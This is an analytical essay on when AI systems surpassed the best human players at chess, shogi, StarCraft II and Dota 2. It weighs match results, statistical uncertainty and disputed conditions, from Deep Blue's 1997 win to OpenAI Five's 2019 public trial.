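Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell developed Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, at Carnegie Mellon University and joined IBM in 1989. Kasparov beat Deep Thought 2–0 that October.

In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a six-game match in Philadelphia. Kasparov studied its play, found weaknesses, and won three of the remaining games and drew two to win the match 4–2. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, recall a consensus that his dominance would have grown if the match had continued.

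For the rematch, IBM doubled the machine's speed to about 200 million positions per second and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work on it full time. Benjamin played against it daily, taking back his own moves until he found where it went wrong. Hsu describes one result in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). Beginners learn from chess books to put their rooks on an open file, a column without pawns. Benjamin showed the team that it can be better to line up pieces on a file that is still closed and open it at the best moment. Hsu built a bonus for this into the machine's chips, and Deep Blue used the idea in the second game in New York.

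### Six games in New York

In Game 1, on 3 May, Kasparov gave up material for a better position, a trade that computers of the time judged badly, and won. Most observers then expected him to win the match easily.

In Game 2, on 4 May, Deep Blue kept Kasparov on the defensive throughout, and he resigned. Chess players on the internet soon found that he could have drawn by checking the king repeatedly. In his *Time* essay *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov explained that he had trusted the machine not to overlook such an escape.

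Games 3 to 5, played from 6 to 10 May, were all draws, although Kasparov had the better position at some point in each. He missed at least one win in game 4, and later analysis found that he had missed another in game 5.

Kasparov lost game 6, on 11 May, in 19 moves and less than an hour. His seventh move let Deep Blue sacrifice a knight for a strong attack. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two familiar moves in the wrong order. Hsu thought Kasparov was gambling that Deep Blue would mishandle the attack, as other programs did. Kasparov later gave a similar explanation.

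The gamble had some basis. Keene (1997) points out in *Blue funk* that the grandmaster Gennadi Timoshenko had played the same line against a computer-assisted opponent in 1996 and concluded that Black could defend. But Deep Blue's team had examined the position about two months before the match, and the machine had rated the attack as worth more than the lost material. The deciding game therefore depended heavily on one wrong guess about Deep Blue, so it is a poor guide to how the two would have done over many games.

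### The disputed conditions

Kasparov had no recent games by the improved machine to study, while IBM's team had hundreds of his. IBM had prepared in secret, and its paper *Deep Blue* lists "methods to disguise the computer's strategy" among the improvements. But a smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had played many public exhibition games, and Kasparov acknowledged that he had accepted the conditions. Schaeffer and Plaat also blame his preparation, because he refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs. Even so, the lack of games to study probably mattered, since studying the machine's play had helped him recover in 1996.

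Kasparov also objected that IBM could change the program between games. *Man vs Machine*, a page on his website, describes his opponent as both the machine and the team that reprogrammed it. IBM answered that the rules allowed these changes and that people had intervened only between games. Chinook's developers had also altered their program during the 1992 match. The practice was legitimate, but it makes the result harder to interpret because Kasparov may not have played the same version in all six games.

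Kasparov's most serious accusation was that a person had helped Deep Blue during game 2. He could not believe that a computer had chosen a quiet bishop move over a chance to win material. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue first preferred a queen move that won material, but deeper search showed that Kasparov would get too much in return. It chose the bishop move after about 15 minutes instead of its usual three. It missed the drawing line at the end of the game because the line was slightly too long for its search. IBM refused to give Kasparov the printouts he wanted and published the machine's logs only later, but it denied cheating, and nobody has produced good evidence of human help.

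Kasparov's complaint that IBM controlled the event had more merit. IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor, so it paid the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat thought this was a fair concern, though they did not doubt the officials' integrity. They noted that the same arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

Kasparov's resignation in game 2 was his own mistake, because he could have drawn. Hsu agreed that a draw was possible, but said that defending for so long had drained Kasparov psychologically. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the missed draw distracted people from how well Deep Blue had played. But if Kasparov had drawn game 2 and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

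### Why there was no third match

Kasparov immediately challenged IBM to ten games over 20 days. He asked for an independent organiser and the records of ten Deep Blue games in advance. The designers would not commit. "There are a lot of great chess players," Joe Hoane, a member of the team, told reporters, according to Deseret News.

By October IBM had declined the challenge and retired Deep Blue from chess. "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on," a spokesperson said. Kasparov replied that the score was one match each and that IBM was taking its profits and running. Keene, who had bet several magnums of champagne that IBM would withdraw, expected many in the chess world to see the decision as cynical.

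IBM was entitled to stop, and a company that has met its goal has little reason to risk a defeat. But a challenger that stops after its first win leaves a misleading record. If a machine exactly as strong as the champion played a match every year until it won one, it would almost certainly retire as the winner eventually.

After leaving IBM, Hsu tried to arrange a match himself. He used his own money to obtain the rights to the chess chip, and in late 1999 he contacted Kasparov's agent, Owen Williams. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), a newspaper chess column, reports Hsu's account that Kasparov had lost interest and that Hsu was giving up.

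*The Week in Chess 271* (Crowther, 2000) published Williams's reply. Williams had told Hsu that Kasparov was "ready, willing and able" to play under the right conditions, but that Hsu's machine should first prove itself against other opponents. Hsu's potential sponsors also wanted the title to be at stake, and Williams would not risk it against an untested machine. So although IBM ended the contest in 1997, it did not cause this second attempt to fail.

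### What a one-point margin says about strength

Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6, or 58%. Using the Elo formula in reverse, the rating gap that best fits this score is

d = 400 × log₁₀(0.583 / 0.417) ≈ 58 points

The uncertainty is much larger than the estimate. Deep Blue had two wins, three draws and one loss, which gives a standard error of about 0.14 for its average score. Two standard errors either side gives a range of 0.30 to 0.86, so Deep Blue could have been anywhere from about 145 rating points weaker than Kasparov to 320 points stronger. This calculation is rough for so few games, and it treats them as independent, although Kasparov said game 2 affected his concentration for the rest of the match.

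The decisive games support the same conclusion. Deep Blue won two of the three, but a player equal in strength to Kasparov would do at least that well half the time. IBM nevertheless calls the score "a resounding victory".

Kasparov outscored Deep Blue 6.5 to 5.5 across the 1996 and 1997 matches, but Deep Blue had improved in between, so the total doesn't measure the strength of the 1997 machine.

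### The matches of 2002 to 2006

Because IBM had retired Deep Blue, further evidence of how humans and computers compared at chess had to come from other computers. Most of them ran commercial programs on ordinary hardware. The table shows the main matches and team events.

| Date | Programs | Human players | Program wins | Human wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 2 | 2 | 4 |
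| January 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| November 2003 | X3D Fritz | Kasparov | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| October 2004 | Hydra, Fritz, Deep Junior | Ponomariov, Topalov, Karjakin | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Adams | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| November 2005 | Hydra, Fritz, Junior | Ponomariov, Kasimdzhanov, Khalifman | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, played Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002 under conditions that favoured him. The developers froze the program beforehand and gave him a copy to practise with for several months. If a game went past move 56, he could stop until the next day and analyse the position with his copy. He led 3–1 after four games but blundered a piece in game 5. In game 6 he sacrificed material for an attack and resigned a position that he could probably have drawn, as Kasparov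 had done in New York. The match ended 4–4.

Kasparov drew both his matches in 2003. In the last game against Deep Junior, he offered a draw from a decent position because he was afraid of blundering. Deep Junior examined about three million positions per second, far fewer than Deep Blue, so speed alone was a poor measure of a program's strength. Across the three drawn matches, each side won four games and drew ten. These 18 results are most consistent with equal strength, but a gap of about 110 rating points in either direction is also plausible.

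The results changed quickly after that. In 2005 Hydra, a purpose-built machine with 64 processors, beat Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, by 5.5 to 0.5. That score best fits a rating gap of about 417 points, but six games are too few to support such a precise figure. A program only 70 points stronger than Adams would do this well about 3% of the time, assuming 40% of games are draws. Critics also thought Adams had prepared less carefully than Kasparov and Kramnik had.

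Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in Bilbao that November, the last known human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions. The programs still won the event 8–4.

Kramnik's second match with Deep Fritz, in Bonn in 2006, avoided most of what Kasparov had complained about. Kramnik received the program more than a month beforehand, and its developers could make only limited changes to its opening book during the match. He could also see its display while it was playing from that book. Under the rules published by ChessPro, the organiser, rather than Fritz's maker ChessBase, chose the arbiter. ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* says that Kramnik would double his $500,000 fee by winning, which gave him a strong incentive.

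Kramnik lost 4–2, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). In game 2, in an even position, he overlooked a checkmate in one move, and in game 6 the program outplayed him. If he had drawn game 2, the score would have been 3.5–2.5, the same as in New York. On its own, the Bonn match was therefore only slightly better evidence than Deep Blue's. But by then the programs had a long run of good results. The Washington Times (2006) reported that people had already resigned themselves to the machines' "clear edge".

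### 1997 or the mid-2000s

The case for 1997 rests on the quality of the opponent. Kasparov was the reigning champion, his rating had just reached a new high of 2820, and the winner's prize was $700,000. Chabris notes in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov kept his title only because it was not at stake. He had never lost a match before. The day after the match ended, Mark Crowther dismissed Kasparov's talk of a future title match, writing that this "WAS the real match" (quoted in *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue*). If the milestone is a machine's first match victory over a reigning champion, it was reached on 11 May 1997, regardless of later results.

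Being better on average than the best human is a different milestone, and experts doubted at the time that Deep Blue had reached it. Schaeffer and Plaat congratulated IBM's team, but they also asked whether the machine was better than the best people and answered "No, at least not yet." They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. They also wanted to see Deep Blue play other leading grandmasters, such as Anatoly Karpov, whose style might have given it more trouble.

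Kramnik came to a similar view by checking the moves. In his foreword to a 2018 history of computer chess by Karsten Müller and Schaeffer, he describes going through the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop before his own first match. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the choice depended on deep calculation, and usually chose a slightly better move when it depended on positional judgement. Kramnik concluded that Kasparov had been much the stronger player and had lost his nerve. This evidence is informative but not decisive, because Kramnik judged only a small number of moves and Deep Blue and Fritz never played a match to test his conclusion.

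Other results suggest that commercial programs had not yet overtaken the best players. In 1998 the program Rebel beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, 5–3, but six of the eight games were at fast time limits. Anand won the two games at normal time limits 1.5–0.5. Deep Junior scored 4.5 out of 9 against a field of strong grandmasters in Dortmund in 2000. Hsu, however, argued from the later drawn matches that an updated Deep Blue would have beaten the champions, since they couldn't beat programs on ordinary computers. He may have been right, but that would not show that the 1997 version was better than Kasparov.

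The evidence for the mid-2000s is much stronger. In the table's four events from 2004 to 2006, programs won 18 games, lost two and drew 16. An equal player would win at least 18 of 20 decisive games only about once in 5,000 attempts. The best-fitting rating gap is 166 points, with a range of about 85 to 265 at two standard errors either side.

These figures combine several programs and opponents, and most of the human players were not the best in the world. If those players averaged 100 points below the best player, the programs' estimated lead over him would shrink to about 65 points, and the bottom of the range would be slightly below zero. So the programs were probably better than the best human by 2006, but the results don't quite settle it. Kramnik thought that beating a top program was still "not totally impossible" in 2006 and that people had no chance by around 2010.

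Kasparov, too, has described the change as gradual. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, he wrote of "the critical years in which computers challenged, then surpassed, human chess players". By the end of the 2000s, even small computers were extremely strong. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, about one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

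## Computer shogi, 2012 to 2017: a retired champion and a victory declared without a match

In the mid-2000s, when chess programs were overtaking the best human players, the strongest shogi programs were only about as good as top amateurs. In shogi, a Japanese board game, two players try to trap each other's king, as in chess, but they can also put captured pieces back on the board as their own. This gives a computer many more moves to consider, which held programs back for decades.

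In 2012 a shogi program beat a former champion who had been retired for eight years. In 2015 the Information Processing Society of Japan declared its project to beat a top professional effectively complete, although no such match had taken place. A program beat the reigning champion in 2017, but the software had improved so much by then that the result is weak evidence of how strong programs were in 2015.

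### Permission to play

On 18 September 2005 Takanori Hashimoto, a professional, beat the program TACOS. According to JAIST, a Japanese research university, it was the first public game without a handicap between a professional and a computer.

Four weeks later the Japan Shogi Association told its professionals not to play programs in public without permission. The Japan Times' *Shogi pros warned not to play computers* (2005) linked the rule to the arrival of competitive software. That June the program Gekisashi had reached the last 16 of a national amateur tournament. According to an old Wikipedia article quoted in a Go forum thread, *Recent computer progress in Shogi*, the association's reasons were the dignity of professionals and a business opportunity. This is poor evidence, but both reasons are plausible, since professionals earn their living from their games and sponsors pay for the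 important ones.

Because of the rule, there were few games between programs and professionals. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5)* (Takizawa, 2019) lists only two major ones from 2006 to 2010. In March 2007 Akira Watanabe, who held one of the two leading titles, beat the program Bonanza in a close game. In October 2010 Akara, a system in which four programs voted on each move, beat Ichiyo Shimizu, a leading women's player.

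The Akara game began as a challenge to the top professionals. In April 2010 the Information Processing Society, marking its fiftieth anniversary, announced in a letter to the association (reprinted by TechWave, 2010) a program strong enough to rank with the Meijin, the holder of the other leading title. The association replied that it admired the society's nerve, and chose Shimizu as the first opponent.

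Shimizu was far from the top of the professional game. *Pro Shogi Player's Rating and Game Records Analysis* (Yamashita, 2014) found that she had won 18% of 163 games against men. It rated her almost 700 points below Yoshiharu Habu, the strongest player of the previous 20 years. With that gap, Shimizu could expect to score about 2 points in 100 games against him. Takizawa thinks programs had reached the level of an average professional by 2010 but not that of the best, and regrets that the best players did not play them more often in those years. Such games would have made it much easier to date when programs caught up.

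### Yonenaga against Bonkras

The next professional to play was the association's president, Kunio Yonenaga. He had watched the program Bonkras win the 2011 world computer championship and offered to play it without a handicap. Yonenaga had won the Meijin title in 1993, but he was now 68 and had retired in 2003. They played in Tokyo on 14 January 2012, with three hours each, and Bonkras won in 113 moves.

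Yonenaga had prepared thoroughly. Takizawa reports in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)* that the developer gave Yonenaga a computer with Bonkras installed, and that he played many practice games. Bonanza's author told him that programs based on Bonanza, as Bonkras was, behaved strangely if he began with an unusual king move. Yonenaga played that move, and for a while he seemed to be holding the program back. Nakagawa, Iida and Wakabayashi, in *将棋情報力学* ("Shogi Information Dynamics"), found from Yonenaga's own assessments of the moves that he thought he was ahead for about the first 70% of the game. The match conditions were generous to Yonenaga, but the game is weaker as evidence because he was no longer one of the best players.

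In its announcement, Fujitsu (2012), whose researcher Eiki Ito wrote Bonkras, called Yonenaga a "former shogi champion" and the result a "decisive victory", but did not give his age or mention his retirement. The announcement also recalled that a computer had beaten "a human champion" at chess in 1997. That comparison overstates Bonkras's achievement, because Kasparov was the reigning champion when he lost, while Yonenaga had won his title almost 19 years before he played Bonkras.

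Press accounts were more careful, though not always consistent. Asiajin (2012), an English-language technology blog, noted that Yonenaga had retired in 2003 but described the game as the first between a "top professional player" and a computer. In March 2013 The Japan Times called him "then a retired pro" and reported that a program had just beaten an active professional in public for the first time. The newspaper evidently excluded Shimizu, who belonged to the separate women's ranks.

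### The team matches

Immediately after losing, Yonenaga announced that five professionals would play five programs. The first team match took place in 2013, and two more followed. The table lists the main games between programs and professionals from 2007 to 2017, with results from Takizawa.

| Date | Programs | Human players | Program wins | Human wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Bonanza | Watanabe | 0 | 1 | 0 |
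| October 2010 | Akara | Shimizu | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2012 | Bonkras | Yonenaga (retired) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| March–April 2013 | Five programs | Five active professionals | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| March–April 2014 | Five programs | Five active professionals | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| March–April 2015 | Five programs | Five active professionals | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| April–May 2016 | Ponanza | Yamasaki | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| April–May 2017 | Ponanza | Amahiko Sato | 2 | 0 | 0 |

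The most impressive computer win in 2013 was GPS Shogi's over Hiroyuki Miura, who had been in the top class of professionals since 2001. The program ran on about 700 computers. The Japan Times opened its report by saying that five professionals had lost that day, although only Miura had played. The report also gave the professionals' correct team score of three losses, one win and one draw.

For the 2014 match, the organisers limited each program to a single processor and barred changes to the programs after a qualifying tournament, and the professionals could practise against them. These conditions were much fairer to the human side than those Kasparov faced in 1997, yet the programs won 4–1. The only professional to win was Masayuki Toyoshima, whom Yamashita's ratings placed second in the country that June. One game is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume the programs would have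 done as well against the very best players.

The professionals then won the 2015 match 3–2. It was the last team match before the Information Processing Society declared its goal achieved.

Over the three years, the programs scored 9.5 points from 15 games, or 63%. This score best fits a rating about 95 points above their opponents', with a range at two standard errors from 75 points weaker to 335 points stronger. The programs won nine of the 14 decisive games, and a player equal to the opponents would win at least nine about 21% of the time.

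Toyoshima was also the only one of the 15 professionals in the top ten of Yamashita's June 2014 ratings. Adding 95 points to the highest average rating the group could have had still gives a rating more than 100 points below Habu's. The uncertainty is large enough that the programs could have been ahead of Habu, and the calculation averages strong and weak programs together. But the games did not show that programs had caught up with the best human.

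### The 2015 declaration

Hitoshi Matsubara, who chaired the society's shogi project, announced its end in November 2015. In *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* ("Declaration of the End of the Computer Shogi Project"), Matsubara (2015) wrote that no program had played a match against a top professional since the project began, but he judged that the project had effectively achieved its goal.

Matsubara acknowledged that "top professional" had no clear definition. He took it to mean a strong player who had held several titles, such as Meijin, for at least a few years. Watanabe had played Bonanza in 2007, but that was before the project started, when programs were weaker.

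In place of a match, Matsubara relied on a statistical analysis by Yoshiyuki Kotani. The society's journal had published Kotani's two-page article in August 2014, in a look back at that year's team match. Its title was a question about whether programs had reached the human top. Matsubara reported only the conclusion, that programs had caught up with top professionals as of February 2015. By "caught up" he meant that a program would probably win more than it lost over many games, not that it would win every game.

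This definition is clear and close to the average superiority that matters for dating a milestone, but it is more demanding than the words "caught up" suggest. A program exactly as strong as the champion would be no more likely than the champion to finish ahead, so a program had to be stronger than the best players to meet Matsubara's definition.

The dates also conflict, because an article from August 2014 could not have measured the strength of programs in February 2015. Kotani may have made a projection, Matsubara may have had a later update in mind, or the date may be wrong.

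Matsubara gave no margin of error either, and he did not specify the program, the hardware or the time limits. These details matter because GPS Shogi on 700 computers is a different opponent from the same program on a desktop. Kotani also had to reach his conclusion indirectly, since no top professional had played a program during the project. Any such estimate depends on assuming some link between the available data and the top professionals, for example that a program's results against lower-ranked players predict its results against Habu.

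Finally, the society was judging its own project. In a 2010 letter, it had told the association that its program could rank with the Meijin, when Takizawa would have put programs at the level of an average professional. The letter was partly for show, but it is still a reason to want outside evidence for the society's next claim.

In the society's defence, it could not make a top professional play. The association controlled that decision and had answered the original challenge by offering Shimizu. Matsubara was also open about the lack of a match, so anyone who read the declaration could see that the society was claiming victory without one. The society was therefore more honest in its declaration than Fujitsu was in its announcement, even though it made the larger claim.

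### Estimating strength from the moves

In a 2014 paper, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program YSS, estimated players' strength without holding a match by measuring how much they lost through their mistakes.

Yamashita had Bonanza search each position to a fixed depth and compared its choice with the move the player made. If the player chose a different move and Bonanza's score then fell, he recorded the size of the fall, on a scale where a pawn was worth 0.87. He left out the first 40 moves, which often follow known openings, and positions where one side was already far ahead. He divided the total loss by the number of moves he examined, including those with no loss, to get the player's mean error, m.

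To turn m into a rating, Yamashita applied the same procedure to games from Shogi Club 24, a website whose players had ratings from 300 to 2700, and fitted a straight line:

rating = 4620 − 3148m

Habu's title games gave a rating of 3246. Working backwards, his mean error was about 0.44, or half a pawn per move.

This method needs fewer games than one based on results, because each game has only one result but dozens of moves. Yamashita found that about 20 games gave a stable estimate, whereas detecting an 80-point gap from results takes roughly 80 decisive games. Baba and Ito later reduced the number to three or four in *Shogi Player's Rating Estimation Method using Fewer Game Records*. They found that close positions reveal the most about a player's strength, so they used a program designed to keep its games close.

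The method works less well for comparing people with programs. Yamashita's formula rated the program NineDayFever at 3793, almost 550 points above Habu, which implies that it would score about 96% against him. A second analysis with a different program as judge gave almost the same rating, but Yamashita thought it was too high.

One reason is that the judge, Bonanza, is itself a program. If it analysed its own games at the same depth, it would find no mistakes, and the formula would give it a rating of 4620. Yamashita estimated its real strength at that depth as about 2700. Programs that evaluate positions similarly may also be overrated, and many developers had built on Bonanza's published code. Yamashita had also fitted his line to human games. Fujita and Takeuchi (2024), in *Differences of Feature or Mean value loss between AI and Humans*, found that people and programs differ in several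 features of their moves, so a line that fits one group may not fit the other.

NineDayFever also had a rating of 3316 on Floodgate, a server where programs play each other. That is only 70 points above Habu's estimate, which would give the program an expected score of 60% instead of 96%. Even the 70 points are doubtful, because Floodgate and Shogi Club 24 have separate pools of players, and Habu's own estimate typically changed by about 100 points from year to year.

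The paper's best evidence that programs had already overtaken people came from ordinary results on Shogi Club 24. The highest human rating on the site reached 3312 in 2012, and Ponanza reached 3453 there in 2013, a gap that implies an expected score of 69% for Ponanza. But strong players on the site mostly played very fast games, which suit computers, and ratings from those games don't show who would win with five hours each. Yamashita did not treat any of these figures as a substitute for a contest, and he ended the paper by saying how much he looked forward to seeing Habu play a program.

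### Ponanza against the Meijin

Habu never played in the series. From 2016, the professionals' representative was the winner of the Eio, a new tournament open to all active professionals. Takayuki Yamasaki won the first Eio and lost both his games to Ponanza. The next winner was Amahiko Sato, the reigning Meijin. He lost to Ponanza on 1 April and 20 May 2017, with five hours per player, about 18 months after the society had declared its goal achieved.

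Sato might not have counted as a top professional under Matsubara's definition, because he had been Meijin for less than a year. That standard would be too strict for most purposes. Sato was the reigning champion, had qualified through an open tournament and played at a serious time limit, so his match was a much better test than the game against Yonenaga.

Two games are still very few. An equal player would win both a quarter of the time, if we ignore draws. Ponanza's full record is more convincing. It had also won its game in each of the three team matches, and in total it had beaten professionals in seven games out of seven. An equal player would do that only once in 128 attempts, and even a program 110 points stronger than its opponents would do it only about 5% of the time. But Ponanza was a different program each year, and most of the professionals it beat were not among the best in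 the country. By 2017 it was probably better than any human, but we can't tell by how much from seven games against mixed opposition.

Working back from 2017 to 2015 is much harder. Hiroyuki Iida, a professional player and computer scientist, estimated that a program needed a Shogi Club 24 rating of about 2750 to win the 2008 world computer championship. Ponanza's rating of 3453 in 2013 implies that the best programs were improving by roughly 140 points a year. At that rate, they would have gained another 300 points between February 2015 and April 2017.

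Suppose the society was wrong, and the best program was 100 points weaker than the champion in February 2015. By April 2017 it would have been 200 points stronger, with about a 58% chance of winning 2–0. If it was already 100 points stronger in 2015, that chance would have been about 83%. The 2–0 result is therefore only 1.4 times as likely if the society was right as if it was wrong. The assumed gain of 300 points is a rough guess, but any large gain over those two years would make the 2017 result weak evidence about 2015.

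Ponanza's victory therefore does not show that the declaration was justified when it was made. The society may well have been right, given Ponanza's online rating in 2013 and its win over Yamasaki months after the announcement. But the evidence at the time fitted programs being equal to the top human players about as well as it fitted their being stronger. In October 2015, a month before the declaration, Takizawa's *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)* put the top programs' strength at "the same as" that of the top human players. His 2019 paper, published after Ponanza had beaten the Meijin, changed this to "stronger than".

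## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, 2018 to 2019: wins under restricted rules

By 2017 programs had beaten the reigning champions at chess, shogi and Go, and AI companies were turning to video games. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professional StarCraft II players. Four months later OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0. Both systems were very strong, but they saw and controlled their games in ways that people can't, and OpenAI Five played a cut-down version of Dota 2.

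| Date | System | Opponent | Machine wins | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Five strong players, four with professional experience | 2 | 1 |
| August 2018 | OpenAI Five | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 |
| August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team of Chinese stars | 0 | 1 |
| December 2018 | AlphaStar | TLO | 5 | 0 |
| December 2018 | AlphaStar | MaNa | 5 | 0 |
| January 2019 | AlphaStar with a camera | MaNa | 0 | 1 |
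| April 2019 | OpenAI Five | OG | 2 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five | 3,193 teams from the public | 7,215 | 42 |

### AlphaStar's ten wins

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. The game runs in real time, so players manage their economy and battles at the same time. They can see only the areas near their own units and buildings. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), and most professionals specialise in one.

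AlphaStar learned by imitating human games and then by playing against other versions of itself. In January 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* announced the program's wins and stated that the matches took place under "professional match conditions". But the program could play only Protoss, and its first opponent, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, was a Zerg professional who had to play Protoss too. According to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss*, TLO put himself in the top 1% of Protoss players but not at professional level.

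Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz was a much better test. He specialised in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. A player equal to MaNa would beat him five times in a row only once in 32 attempts, so AlphaStar was probably stronger than him under the conditions of the match. But he faced a different version of the program in each game, which made it hard to use what he had learned in the previous game.

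AlphaStar also saw every visible part of the map at once. A person sees one screenful in detail and has to move the game's camera to look elsewhere, which takes time and attention. The wider view made it easier for AlphaStar to fight in several places at once.

The biggest dispute was about speed. In its announcement, DeepMind cited AlphaStar's average of about 280 actions per minute, which was lower than MaNa's 390 and TLO's 678. Five days later, DeepMind added a note that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

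Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined when these bursts happened. In the second game, MaNa's fastest five seconds came early, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's came during the battle that probably decided the game. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found that players typically peaked in combat at 200 to 350 actions per minute, or about 17 to 29 actions in five seconds. In each of its wins against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at no fewer than about 42 actions in five seconds, without a misplaced click. Control this fast and precise can let a smaller army beat a larger one.

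Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed. He had to judge by eye which actions were part of combat, and he didn't consider himself an expert on the game, but he found a large gap in speed.

DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions instead. It had trained a new version that had to move a camera, and this version was almost as strong as one that saw the whole map. But the comparison changed only the camera and used ratings from games between programs, so it could not show how much speed had mattered against people.

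MaNa beat a camera version in a live game on 24 January 2019. DeepMind had trained this version for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat him, so his win doesn't prove that the wider view had decided the earlier match. MaNa also found a form of harassment that the program handled badly. Korzekwa thought the camera and the shorter training were the main reasons for the program's loss, but he could not rule out that the earlier versions had the same weakness.

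### The Grandmaster ranking

In July 2019 DeepMind began a fairer test, in which a new version of AlphaStar played anonymously in ordinary ranked games on the European server. It could play all three races, had to use a camera view, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, though the game's own statistics could count one of these actions as up to three. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three were in Grandmaster, the game's top league, and the program placed above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players.

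The remaining 0.2% of players is about 180 people on one server. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* said below its headline that AlphaStar had beaten "all but the very best humans". In DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), TLO, who helped set the new limits and co-authored the research, said that the program's control "doesn't feel superhuman". MaNa said in the same announcement that he could still spot weaknesses.

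Because AlphaStar played anonymously, opponents could not prepare for it or try the same trick on it repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that they had not directly measured how well it would hold up under repeated play, and they cut short an earlier round of games because its anonymity had been compromised. Players published replays of games they believed were against AlphaStar. Korzekwa watched the suspected program in these replays trap itself inside its base with its own buildings and stick with failing strategies.

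DeepMind did not claim that this version was better than the best humans. But the research project AI Impacts dates "superhuman" play to 2018 in its record of StarCraft progress. In the accompanying text, Korzekwa (2020) cautions that the win over MaNa "does not imply that AlphaStar was in general a stronger player". A forecaster who copied only the dates would place superhuman play a year before a stricter test in which AlphaStar ranked below the best players.

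### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the other team's base. OpenAI Five was five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero.

In early August 2018, OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against strong players, losing only the third game, in which the audience deliberately gave it a bad set of heroes, according to OpenAI. The match also gave every hero its own invulnerable courier, a unit that brings items to the heroes. A team normally had only one courier, which the enemy could kill. With a constant supply of healing items, OpenAI Five could keep attacking when its heroes would otherwise have had to retreat.

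OpenAI dropped this rule shortly before The International, the biggest Dota 2 tournament of the year, and the system lost both its games there, first to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, and then to a team of Chinese stars. OpenAI wrote in *The International 2018* (2018) that it did not think the courier change had caused the losses. That may be right, since the opponents were also much better and a third party had picked the heroes, but two games are too few to separate the effects of three changes.

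OpenAI then trained the system for much longer, and on 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) described this as superhuman performance. The score alone is weak evidence of that, as with Ponanza's 2–0 win over Sato.

The match also used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The smaller pool gave the system far fewer combinations to learn, with about 4.9 million ways to pick two teams of five instead of about 22 quadrillion. It also excluded most of the heroes that professionals had spent years mastering. OpenAI (2019) reported training the system with up to 25 heroes, but its play with the added heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was not improving fast enough to be ready for the match.

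OpenAI also removed several items that let a player control extra units, and it used hand-written rules to choose which items the heroes bought and to move the courier. These rules spared the network some decisions, but Berner and colleagues thought it might have played better if it had learned to make those decisions itself.

OpenAI Five received all the information available to its team at every step, while a person has to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues did not think these differences in information gave the system a significant advantage, but they had no test that removed the differences. The system's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds.

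### The public trial

From 18 to 21 April, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. In 3,140 of its wins, the human team quit, sometimes before the main game began. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%.

This record covers far more opponents than the OG match did, but most of them were much weaker than OG. The 42 losses are more informative. They came against 29 teams, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten of those games. Three other teams each won three in a row.

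The ten wins were also consecutive. A team with an even chance in each game would win any given ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, so this team was probably the favourite whenever it played. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributed the team's streak to consistent "split-pushing", attacking buildings in different parts of the map while avoiding large fights, which were one of the system's strengths.

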